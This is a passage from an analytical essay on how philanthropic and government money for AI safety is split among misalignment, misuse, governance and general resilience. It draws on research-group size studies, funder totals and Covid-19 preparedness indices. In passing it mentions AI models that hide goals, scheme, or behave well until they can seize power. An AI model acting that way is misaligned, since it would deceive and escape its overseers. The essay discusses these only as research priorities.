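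A general measure avoids some of the dilution that comes from hedging across named threats, because one emergency centre can use the same staff against several of them. But the centre may also need a minimum level of resources to work, and with only half of that it might be useless against every threat.

### How big a research group has to be

Nobody has measured these curves for AI safety, and the nearest evidence comes from other research. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, converted British university departments' ratings from a 2008 national assessment into a quality score for each group and compared it with the number of researchers.

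Larger groups tended to do better. Kenna and Berche explain this by the number of pairs who can work together, which is $N(N-1)/2$ in a group of $N$ people, so doubling a group from five to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. But nobody can collaborate closely with everyone in a very large group, so at some size, which they call the breakpoint, the group splits into subgroups and quality rises more slowly or stops rising.

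Kenna and Berche then asked where a discipline should put an extra researcher. In a simplified version of their model, a group's quality equals its size up to 12.5 people, their breakpoint for applied mathematics, and stays at 12.5 above that. A group's strength is its quality multiplied by its size. Moving two people from a group of 30 to a group of 10 raises the combined strength from 475 to 494, but moving them to a group of 4 lowers it from 391 to 386. The effect changes from a loss to a gain at half the breakpoint, which they define as the critical mass. They conclude that funders should favour medium-sized groups over large ones, and that small groups must reach critical mass to survive.

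| Field | Estimated critical mass (researchers) |
|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or fewer |
| Applied mathematics | 6.2 ± 0.9 |
| Politics and international studies | 12.5 ± 2.1 |
| Physics | 12.7 ± 2.4 |
| Medical sciences | 20.4 ± 4.0 |
| Computer science | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 |

Computer science has three figures because three breakpoints fitted the data about equally well. Kenna and Berche suspect that computer science is several subjects with different ways of working. They left out engineering because they saw no clear pattern in it. This is unfortunate because much AI safety work resembles engineering.

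Good groups also attract money and staff, so quality may cause size. Kenna and Berche reply that if this were the main cause, groups would keep growing with quality and there would be no breakpoint. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on the shape of a curve in one year's ratings, and they accept that success probably contributes to growth to some extent.

These estimates show no cliff like the one in the invented example. A follow-up, *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), distinguishes the breakpoint, where the gains from size slow down, from the popular idea of a threshold above which quality improves. A later paper on the same model, *Academic research groups* (2015), acknowledges that several citation analyses found no evidence of such a threshold. A group of four is therefore likely to be weaker per person than a group of twelve, but there is little reason to think it achieves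 nothing.

### Many small grants or a few large ones

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on whether funders should give large sums to a few scientists or smaller sums to many. Nineteen of the studies compared grant size with scientific results. In 17 of these, larger grants brought no measurable benefit, worse results, or gains that levelled off or shrank above some size. The other two found that more money was associated with better results, but didn't test whether the gains shrank for the largest grants.

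The funding level at which returns diminish varies widely. Among 2,938 grants from one of the US National Institutes of Health, a laboratory's output rose only modestly once its funding passed about $250,000 to $300,000, and fell above about $750,000. At another institute, which covers mental health, returns diminished above about $4.5 million. In South Africa, a programme of well-funded research chairs increased publications, but each extra paper cost 22 times as much as a paper by an equally strong researcher without a chair.

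Very small grants also look inefficient, so Aagaard and colleagues don't conclude that smaller is always better. Several studies found that teams of around five to eight people were the most productive. Aagaard and colleagues suggest that the funding needed for critical mass "may not necessarily be very high".

Much of this evidence is about biomedicine in North America, and nearly all of it relies on publication and citation counts. Ten of the 24 studies of funding and performance only correlated the two, without adjusting for other differences. Citation counts may also undervalue unusual work, in which case the studies could understate the benefit of funding many different people.

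### Splitting among teams and splitting among threats

A funder could accept all of this and still concentrate on one threat. Aagaard and colleagues looked only at funding for individuals and groups, and deliberately left out research on how to divide money between disciplines. Their findings suggest splitting $10 million among ten teams instead of giving it all to one, but all ten could be looking for hidden goals in AI models. One argument in the review is that each grant is an experiment, so more grants mean more chances of a breakthrough. By that reasoning, ten approaches to misalignment would count as ten experiments, even though none of them would help against an engineered pandemic.

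The group-size studies have a similar limit, since they estimate critical mass for a group in one place, but here the limit favors hedging. If a safety team needs 25 people, roughly the highest estimate for computer science, a field with 600 technical researchers could staff 24 such teams, or six for each of four threats. Dilution would be a serious problem at this scale only if a threat needed hundreds of people before work on it achieved anything.

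Spreading effort might dilute it for some threats. A method that aligns a model most of the time may not prevent a takeover, whereas a university laboratory that publishes half as many papers has still done half the work. Research on the most advanced models may also need expensive computing and the cooperation of the companies that own them, which ten small teams could find harder to get than one large one. Delay may also matter more than it does in university science, where it is rarely disastrous if ten small laboratories each take 20 years to make a discovery.

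The studies of groups and grants are therefore better evidence about ordinary research, such as building tests for dangerous abilities, than about an effort that has to succeed completely.

### Which people are scarce

In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time at organisations devoted to AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Technical staff doubled from about 300 to 600, and staff in policy, governance and advocacy grew from about 100 to 500. Among technical staff, roughly 120 were at groups that mainly study the inner workings of models and 100 at groups that mainly test them. Only about ten were at groups specialising in AI control, which tries to keep untrustworthy models from doing harm. These figures sort groups by kind of research, so they don't show how many people work on each threat.

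The figures are rough guesses, based largely on websites and staff lists. They omit academics who work on safety without using the label, and many Chinese groups. Company staff are especially hard to count. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. By her count, four leading companies had about 373 safety staff, or 3.4 per cent of their employees. About 200 of these were at OpenAI, compared with only 25 in the 2025 figures.

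The number of technical staff has doubled, matching the step from 12 units to 24 in the invented example. If the minimum for each threat has stayed the same, the dilution argument is weaker than it was in 2022. But the minimum may have risen, because researchers now have to understand far more capable models.

The field is also split into very small organisations. More than half of the technical groups in 2025 had five people or fewer, which is below the lowest estimate of critical mass for computer science. Many share offices or work with larger groups, so the comparison may be too harsh. But it suggests that a funder worried about dilution should consider the number of separate organisations as well as the number of threats.

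Money seems less scarce than people who can decide how to spend it. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, the author expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year. If the foundation hires one fewer, that money is usually delayed by a year. A commenter doubted this and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million immediately. The author replied that such groups might want a wider range of donors, fall below the foundation's standard for extra funding, or be waiting for someone to review them, any of which could leave a good organisation short of money even when the foundation has plenty.

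Good projects and founders are scarce too. The same post describes dozens of projects that nobody has started, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and better technology for verifying compliance with agreements. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the leader of the foundation's AI governance team advertises for recruiters to find people who could run such projects.

Creating an organisation to fill a gap takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant or answering an application. A foundation with few grantmakers that tries to cover every neglected threat will therefore spend less money in total. Coefficient Giving has still moved towards filling gaps, and closed an open call for proposals to free up staff for it. Its grantmakers evidently think the gaps are worth the extra staff time, though their judgment doesn't establish what the returns are.

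Training fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 junior researchers to finish in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field a year earlier, but there are too few senior researchers to supervise them. If a funder persuades a senior researcher to switch from misalignment to another threat, misalignment research may lose several people's worth of work.

But much of the labour can't switch so easily. A virologist who starts working on DNA screening was probably never going to study neural networks, so hiring her takes nothing from alignment. Dilution is a bigger danger with people whose skills every programme needs, such as grantmakers, managers and policy staff. A funder can reduce it by recruiting specialists from outside AI safety, provided they don't all need the same few managers.

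### Diluting the message

Campaigners' message can lose force even if nobody changes jobs. If AI safety comes to mean everything from extinction to faulty chatbots, the public may stop noticing the warning about extinction, or politicians may pass a law on chatbots and think they have dealt with AI safety.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, considers the related objection that talk of extinction usefully focuses attention and funding. She accepts that focus has value, but thinks it does harm when it crowds out other research or reduces public trust in AI governance. People may conclude that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and practical lawmakers may dismiss the subject as science fiction.

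She would instead treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, like the safety of aircraft or medicines. That would bring in experts on software security and engineering who feel that their work is ignored in a debate about extinction. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she wants measures that people can support without agreeing on the odds of extinction, such as making self-driving cars obey speed limits. She argues that early successes on such problems could win support for work on long-term risks.

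Many of these potential allies already exist. Kasirzadeh and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023 and found that very few dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two thirds proposed or tested a practical safeguard. The review shows that the research is broad, but it doesn't show that a broader message persuades anyone.

Allies may also support only part of the agenda. An engineer who joins a campaign for reporting AI accidents could strongly oppose MIRI's proposed treaty to halt superintelligence. A wide coalition is therefore most useful for measures all its members want, such as incident reporting, and less useful to a campaign with a single demand that most of them reject.

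A blunt warning can attract attention. On 9 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, which suggests that people don't always dismiss talk of extinction as science fiction. But the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the same week, so the warning wasn't the only cause, and nobody knows how the public would have reacted to a broader warning.

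A narrow message can also distort the thinking of the people who repeat it. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a LessWrong post, describes a researcher who had become fairly sure that alignment would be easy. Colleagues told him to keep working on it because of the remaining 1 per cent chance that it wouldn't be. The post argues that people should notice when their top priority has become perhaps 100 times less important, and should feel free to work on something else. In the comments, its author speculates that early advocates such as Eliezer Yudkowsky played down other concerns partly because those concerns weakened the case for uniting around alignment. Another commenter objected that few experts expect alignment to be easy, and the author agreed that 99 per cent confidence would be too high.

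A funder doesn't have to settle this to choose a portfolio. It can fund one organisation that campaigns only about extinction and another that works quietly on DNA screening and never mentions superintelligence. The conflict is sharper for a spokesperson with ten minutes in front of a committee. Researchers could test the two approaches by randomly showing people either a warning about extinction alone or one that includes other harms, then asking which policies they support. Asking again a few months later would show whether mentioning other harms had won support for preventing extinction or drawn support away from it.

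## Where money and effort go now

People who favour general measures and people who would concentrate on misalignment both say their preferred work is neglected. If returns diminish, an extra dollar usually does more in a field with little funding. Testing these claims requires knowing how much funding each kind of work already gets, but most published totals are reported by funder rather than by threat.

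### Totals by funder

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
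| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |

The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders also give through each other. The money also comes from fewer people than the list suggests. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its two main donors, is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. If Moskovitz and his advisers misjudge a threat, the mistake could affect several rows.

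Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports slightly different figures, with commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. That description doesn't mention policy work, and Manifund reached its $409 million for 2025 by adding up two funds in Coefficient's public grants list, so the two totals may not cover the same work. Coefficient's giving to all causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, was also over $1 billion in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which makes it easy to confuse with the 2026 figure for AI.

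The other large estimates are less certain. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) promised at least $1 billion over the following year, but that covers all the foundation's programmes, including research on diseases such as Alzheimer's. The $250 million figure is a guess at the AI safety share. By November the foundation still hadn't published a list of the $130 million in resilience grants it was finalising in June. A summer estimate for Longview was $350 million, calculated by doubling the January-to-June growth in a running total on its website. The current estimate of $200 million matches a target in recruitment material that Longview has since taken down.

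### Companies and governments

The table leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which could be as large as Coefficient's. By Olson's count, four leading companies have about 373 safety staff. If each cost $1 million a year (an invented figure) including computing, the companies would be spending about $373 million, slightly more than Coefficient reported for 2025.

Government spending is also missing. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a collection of documented grants up to June 2026, includes $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), $74 million from the British research agency ARIA and $36.5 million from Canada. It concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That seems doubtful, because the collection counts only itemised grants, which total about $335 million from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026. Coefficient alone reports committing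 $519 million in 2024 and 2025. Philanthropy was probably still ahead, unless the collection misses as much government money as philanthropic money.

### Claims that cyber and resilience work is neglected

The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) estimates that for every $400 invested in advancing AI, about $1 goes to philanthropic research on AI safety and security. It adds that almost none of that dollar funds research that overlaps with cybersecurity.

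The ratio is very rough. The Forum compares investment of hundreds of billions of dollars a year with safety funding of about $200 million. Even $200 billion divided by $200 million is 1,000, not 400. Using the $570 million above would give a ratio of about 350. These figures show that safety funding is small, but not which part of it is the most neglected.

The claim about cybersecurity rests on a consultation with researchers and funders in ten countries and on a map of large commitments that the Forum calls illustrative. Some researchers told the Forum that reviewers found their work too applied for research funding but too immature for implementation funding. A representative of one American philanthropy said that getting from a call for proposals to payment took about five months at best. AISI estimates that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete doubles in about the same time,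 so a project could be out of date before the money arrives.

The Forum is inviting funders to join its own programme, so it has an interest in finding a gap. It also reports an important exception, the Hewlett Foundation's July 2026 pledge of $100 million over five years to a programme whose first priority is protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats. Some government money reaches the overlap too. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute has offered grants of up to £200,000 for research in fields such as cyberattacks and AI misuse. The claim is plausible for philanthropic research up to mid-2026, but it doesn't show that society as a whole neglects cyber-defence. G7 governments spend far more on cybersecurity research than philanthropists do.

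Founders Pledge claims that fewer funders invest in resilience than in preventing the release of dangerous AI, but doesn't give a count. Some grant data are consistent with this. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified about $34 million in recommendations that year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by the intended recipients' recent work. AI got 86 per cent and biosecurity 7.5 per cent. Catastrophic-risk work outside those two fields got about $161,000, or 0.5 per cent, although the fund used to support more work on resilience to all kinds of hazards.

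Other funders are also narrowing their scope. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund is closing, and its replacement will for now support biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI. But the AI category can include resilience work. The 2025 figures would count a group that helps governments respond to AI emergencies as an AI organisation, so they probably understate work on resilience to AI in particular.

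Founders Pledge has recommended shutdown mechanisms and general disaster preparation, but none of the five grants described in its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) pays for either. The grants total about $1.16 million, of which $700,000 pays for tests of whether AI models will manipulate people, which the EU's AI Office needs to enforce its rules. The rest goes to making test results comparable, defending Britain's AI safety institutions politically, and helping about 130 organisations coordinate their responses to events such as a major model release. Of the five, the coordination grant comes closest to resilience.

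### OpenAI's cyber-defence commitment

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI (the company, not the foundation) announced a much larger sum, $1 billion, for subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, along with training, technical support and partnerships (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Priority goes to water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks, non-profits and maintainers of open-source software. OpenAI wants them to use the full amount within six months.

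At face value, that is nearly twice what the funders in the table gave to AI safety in 2025. But OpenAI's *Daybreak* page describes the offer as $1 billion in credits for the company's own product. If OpenAI charges more than the models cost to run, the offer costs it less than $1 billion. A water company can use the credits to find flaws in old software, but not to pay an engineer to fix the pumps. Once the credits run out, it may have to pay OpenAI or lose the tools.

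The developer's offer of $1 billion in credits doesn't fill the gap in independent research that the Paris Peace Forum described. The Forum complains that researchers already depend on AI developers for access to the systems they are supposed to assess, and credits from a developer wouldn't change that. The offer could still make a big difference to practical defence, even if the credits cost the developer only a fraction of $1 billion to provide.

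### Dividing the money by threat

Two obvious sources for a breakdown by threat have serious gaps. Coefficient's public grants list omits some of its largest grants. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey of research programmes, deliberately leaves out misuse, policy and resilience. It does cover some tests for dangerous abilities, and lists 29 papers and posts on whether models deceive, scheme or hide their abilities, compared with six on biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. These counts don't measure spending.

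A rough estimate can start with the sums for which Coefficient Giving gave both an amount and a purpose in September 2026:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation doing alignment research.
- At least $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models.
- $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.
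- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.
- At least $150 million for biosecurity so far in 2026.

Each sum is classified by the harm it is mainly meant to reduce. The first three count as work on misalignment. The sum for Epoch AI counts as governance and information, because its data can inform decisions about any threat. General resilience covers measures that help people withstand or respond to many kinds of harm. The table shows how the shares change when biosecurity and OpenAI's cyber-defence commitment are treated differently.

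| What counts | Misalignment | Misuse | Governance and information | General resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI grants only | 78% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Biosecurity added, as misuse | 52% | 33% | 15% | 0% |
| OpenAI's $1 billion also added, as misuse | 16% | 79% | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI's $1 billion added as general resilience instead | 16% | 10% | 5% | 69% |

Every row has reasonable arguments for it. Screening DNA orders defends against misuse whether or not the attacker uses AI, which is a reason to include biosecurity. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* cites AI as a reason to worry about new biological weapons, but also asks for ways to respond if prevention fails, which could help in a natural pandemic. Cyber-defence applies whoever the attacker is but does nothing against a biological virus, so someone who wants defences against every kind of harm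 wouldn't call it general.

Even small grants can be hard to classify. When Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, its list of AI grants included $37,000 to SecureBio, a biosecurity group, for improving tests of AI models. Sorting grants by the recipient's field instead of the funder's programme would move this one from AI to biosecurity.

The shares cover only the grants that Coefficient chose to publicise. They probably understate governance, since none of the five items is a grant for policy work. In the *Genealogy*'s itemised grants for 2023, governance received $18.4 million and technical safety $24.6 million, so governance had 43 per cent of the two combined. The shares also mix commitments over one, two and three years. Counting only one year of the Redwood and Epoch grants would raise biosecurity's share in the second row from 33 to about 40 per cent.

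The label "resilience" can mislead too. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million would be about 13 per cent of the 2026 total in the table of funders, and all of it comes under a programme called AI resilience. But the programme includes model safety, which most people would count as work on misalignment, and the effects of AI on young people. General resilience might therefore get most of the money or very little, depending on grants the foundation has not yet listed.

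### Who else would pay

The first two rows of the breakdown show that philanthropists give far more to misalignment than to general resilience. If both were equally important and equally easy to improve, a donor who looked only at philanthropy should give the next dollar to resilience. But hospitals and governments also have reasons to pay for resilience. A hospital loses money when a cyberattack shuts it down, and voters blame a government that handles a blackout badly. They would have these reasons even if nobody were worried about AI, which is the best argument for leaving general resilience to them.

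AI companies have a commercial reason to fund work on misalignment too, because they can't easily sell an agent that ignores its instructions. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, work in some sense on adjusting models' behaviour through training. But a company has less reason to fund research on models that would behave well until they could seize power. Customers wouldn't notice the problem beforehand, and most of the victims would be people who never bought the product. So companies may spend a lot on alignment and still neglect the kind of misalignment that people like Krueger and Christiano fear most.

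Those expected to fund resilience may not do so in time. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that organisations running essential services have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their cyber-defences. OpenAI's subsidy would have been less necessary if they had been willing and able to pay. Founders Pledge describes the US, British and EU bodies that test AI models as small teams that need to grow quickly, and says political support for Britain's has weakened. British officials also failed to finish acting on many of the lessons from their pandemic exercises, although the government had strong reasons to do so.

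A donor can still do some good by funding a project that a government would pay for later, but the benefit is limited to the length of the delay. Suppose a foundation could start building a national AI emergency centre now, and the government would otherwise start three years later. If the centre takes two years to build either way, the foundation's money buys protection in years three to five, after which the government's centre would have existed anyway. If the danger is spread evenly over ten years, 30 per cent of it falls in those three years.

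Someone with short timelines might think that 80 per cent of the danger falls in the first three years. In that case, the share covered barely rises, to 32 per cent, because the centre would miss the first two years whoever paid for it. But if a measure works immediately, such as security software that a hospital can install this month, a three-year head start would cover the full 80 per cent. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for donors to pay for fast resilience measures instead of waiting for governments, but do little to strengthen the case for slow ones.

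Donors can also try to get the natural payers, such as governments and companies, to act. One of the Founders Pledge grants gives $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and media work to defend the country's AI safety institutions. If money spent by AISI does as much good per dollar as the charity's other grants, this one would break even by raising the chance of preserving a $159 million budget by less than a tenth of a percentage point. That is a small effect, but it is hard to tell whether a campaign has achieved it. Donors can use the same approach for tailored measures, for example by campaigning for a law that makes every DNA supplier screen its orders.

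All these comparisons could soon be out of date. Nan Ransohoff estimates that new AI fortunes could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending, according to the announcement of the Transformative AI Fund. If a tenth of the lower figure went to AI safety, it would be twice the 2026 total. The fund's founders expect a shortage of organisations that can use the money well.

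People already disagree about how serious that shortage would be. *$1 billion is not enough* argues that the OpenAI Foundation, whose stake in OpenAI was worth well over $150 billion, should give away tens of billions each year. A critic replied that giving away even $10 billion productively is close to impossible, and that billions for AI safety would attract fraud and mediocre research. Its author answered that established global health charities could absorb several billion, but agreed that giving is harder in newer fields such as AI safety.

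Some general measures, like global health programs, can use large amounts of money. A government or foundation can buy backup generators, protective masks and food stocks in bulk from existing suppliers, whereas alignment research needs senior researchers who take years to train. If far more money arrives, general resilience may be able to use a larger share of it, even if alignment research is the better use of the next million dollars today.

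## Whether general resilience can be measured

General resilience is harder to test than defences against specific threats. A government can count the backup generators it buys, but the count doesn't show whether its hospitals would keep working through a long blackout. For specific threats, researchers can send DNA suppliers test orders that should fail screening and see how many get through, or train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether a detector finds it. A general precaution may only prove its worth in a crisis, which could come 20 years after the money is spent, or never. Until then, an emergency centre's annual reports may not show whether it is excellent or useless.

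In the three-threat example, the tailored measure averts 42.5 per cent of the expected harm and the general measure averts 35 per cent. Suppose the 35 per cent is an average, and the general measure is equally likely to avert 50 per cent or 20 per cent. A funder who can't tell which is true should choose the tailored measure. With a reliable test, the funder could switch to the general measure if it would avert 50 per cent and otherwise keep the tailored one. This would avert 46.25 per cent on average, 3.75 percentage points more than choosing the tailored measure without a test.

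### A ranking published just before Covid-19

Covid-19 was the best natural test of a preparedness score. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries out of 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, using 85 indicators ranging from laboratories to political stability. The average score was about 40. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, even though Britain relied on an influenza plan.

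The index covers outbreaks of any disease, but not blackouts or runaway AI, so it measures general capacity for only one kind of threat. That should have made it easier for the index to predict which countries would do well.

At first, countries that scored better on the Global Health Security Index seemed to do worse against COVID-19. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on their record up to 15 May 2020. It gave equal weight to cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of patients who had recovered. The United States came 32nd, Britain 35th, and the Netherlands, third in the index, came last. New Zealand, 35th in the index, did best. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41.

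This was a crude test, because the pandemic had started earlier in some countries and countries that tested more people found more cases. The recovery figures were also unreliable. Britain's rate was given as 0.45 per cent and New Zealand's as 124 per cent, which is impossible. But *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) looked only at deaths in the first half of 2020 and also found that countries with higher scores had more of them. The same was true of scores from the World Health Organization's preparedness reviews.

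### What changed the result

The relationship between preparedness and death rates depended partly on when it was measured. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared the major EU countries and Britain at several dates. Better-prepared countries had higher death rates early on. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation between preparedness and death rates, and by July 2021 the better-prepared countries had lower death rates.

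Another part was missing data. A country with good laboratories and death registers reports more of its deaths, so preparation can make its record look worse. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* made the corrections one at a time, comparing countries of similar income 300 days after their first reported case. Before any correction, a 10 per cent higher index score went with a 3 per cent higher death rate. After correction for unreported deaths, it went with a 7 per cent lower rate, and after a further correction for age, the rate was about 10 per cent lower. The last figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from no difference to a rate 19.5 per cent lower.

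Age matters because Covid-19 mostly killed old people, and rich countries, which tend to score well, have more of them. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, studied 183 countries using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number of Covid-19 deaths it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate:

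$$\text{mortality ratio} = \frac{\text{excess deaths}}{\sum_i u_i p_i}$$

Here $u_i$ is the American death rate in age group $i$ and $p_i$ is the number of people in that age group in the country. Suppose two countries each had 10,000 excess deaths, but American rates would have produced 20,000 in the older country and 5,000 in the younger one. Their ratios would be 0.5 and 2, so by this measure the older country did four times as well despite having the same number of deaths.

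The table shows how the correlation with the index changed. A positive figure means that countries with higher scores had more deaths.

| Study | Countries | Deaths counted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Worldwide | Deaths per million, early 2020 | 0.31 |
| Goldschmidt | Major EU countries and Britain | Deaths per person, early in the pandemic | 0.52 |
| Goldschmidt | The same | Deaths per person, by July 2021 | −0.55 |
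| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess deaths, 2020–2021 | 0.11 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | The same, adjusted for age | −0.39 |

Ledesma and colleagues conclude that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths, but their result depends on whose death estimates they use. Their main analysis used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link between deaths and the overall score disappeared. Many countries in Africa and Asia lack reliable death records, so all three groups estimated deaths there with statistical models. For countries scoring below 40, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times the World Health Organization's.

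Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two groups rely too much on reported deaths, which leave out many deaths in poor countries. They may be right, but a model that assumes weak health systems lead to more deaths will find more deaths in badly prepared countries because of that assumption. Three of the eight authors work at NTI, which helped to create the index.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* by limiting their analysis to 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was no longer statistically significant in most years. A modest effect is harder to detect in smaller groups, so this doesn't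 prove that preparation was useless. Jang and colleagues think the index mainly reflects broader strengths, such as wealth and stable institutions.

Among the index's components, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio in the 183-country study. The correlations for exercising response plans (−0.12) and emergency response operations (−0.03) were much weaker and not statistically significant. The United States had the highest overall score but only the 41st lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues note that the index listed resources and plans but did not forecast how governments would use them.

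Age adjustment also matters less among some groups of countries. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that it barely changed the ranking of a selected group, perhaps because their populations were more alike than those of the whole world. According to a briefing from New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre, the index predicted deaths well only in countries that aren't islands. Islands can close their borders more easily, which may matter more than their plans.

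A funder should be wary of a scorecard for AI resilience that counts laws, plans and agencies. Researchers had data on one virus from nearly every country and still can't separate the effect of preparation from the effect of good government. An AI emergency may provide far fewer cases to compare.

### Why preparation wins few votes

Politicians have little reason to pay for benefits that nobody can see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American data on natural disasters, government spending and election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point on average.

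Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on natural disaster preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, though presidents gain no votes by spending it. They could make this estimate because disasters happen often enough to compare places and years. Nobody could calculate an equivalent figure for AI catastrophes, so the $15 is not evidence that an AI emergency centre would be good value.

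Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study that found voters opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information about the advantages of preparing, not because they lacked experience with disasters. If so, credible measurements of resilience, which no one has yet produced, could win support as well as improve spending.

Kapoor and Narayanan put more of the blame on how government works. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that resilience requires many bodies to cooperate. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to work together, and someone has to build warning systems and pass information to hospitals and schools. Somebody can block or delay the work at each stage. A president can restrict AI companies with far less help, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act. Restrictions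 also place the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find morally satisfying.

This also makes failure harder to trace, because when ten agencies share a task and nobody does it, each can blame the other nine. But the number of possible vetoes can't be the whole explanation. A British government with a parliamentary majority faces fewer vetoes than an American president, yet British officials did not finish acting on many of the lessons from their pandemic exercises. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is about the United States and doesn't compare it with other countries, so it is hard to know how much better a simpler system would do.

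### How Britain checks its own readiness

Britain has since added several checks. Its National Capabilities Assessment rates the government's preparedness against the reasonable worst cases in its planning assumptions. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the 2026 assessment was the first to have a dedicated red team, a group that challenges the assessors' conclusions. The red team, supported by the Government Office for Science, held sessions on all 23 of the government's response capabilities.

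A red team can catch a department that rates itself too generously, but is less likely to catch a mistake that the whole government shares, because the assessment is internal and starts from the government's own worst-case scenarios. A department could get a good rating for every listed scenario and still be unready for an unlisted one. The Cabinet Office says it is dealing with the "systemic findings", but its progress report doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were or whether anyone has fixed them.

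The government also plans to have panels of outside experts examine its preparations for the most serious national risks, and ran a pilot in December 2025. *UK Resilience Academy* (Jarvis, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, presents the panels as a response to a recommendation from the Covid-19 inquiry. If the government allows it, the panels could challenge the choice of scenarios as well as the ratings.

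Since September 2024, officials have also assessed how well local emergency partnerships could handle evacuations, floods, fuel shortages, cyber incidents and other problems. These assessments have exposed gaps between local and national plans, which a purely national assessment could easily miss. The partnerships have begun to review each other too. Peers know which questions to ask, though they may go easy on colleagues who will later review them.

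Exercise PEGASUS was the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Its three core days involved national departments, the devolved governments and local partnerships. Its initial findings fed into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, and the full report is due this winter. Britain's earlier exercises also produced sensible recommendations, so a better measure of PEGASUS would be the share of its recommendations that officials have carried out two years later.

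### What tests of tailored measures miss

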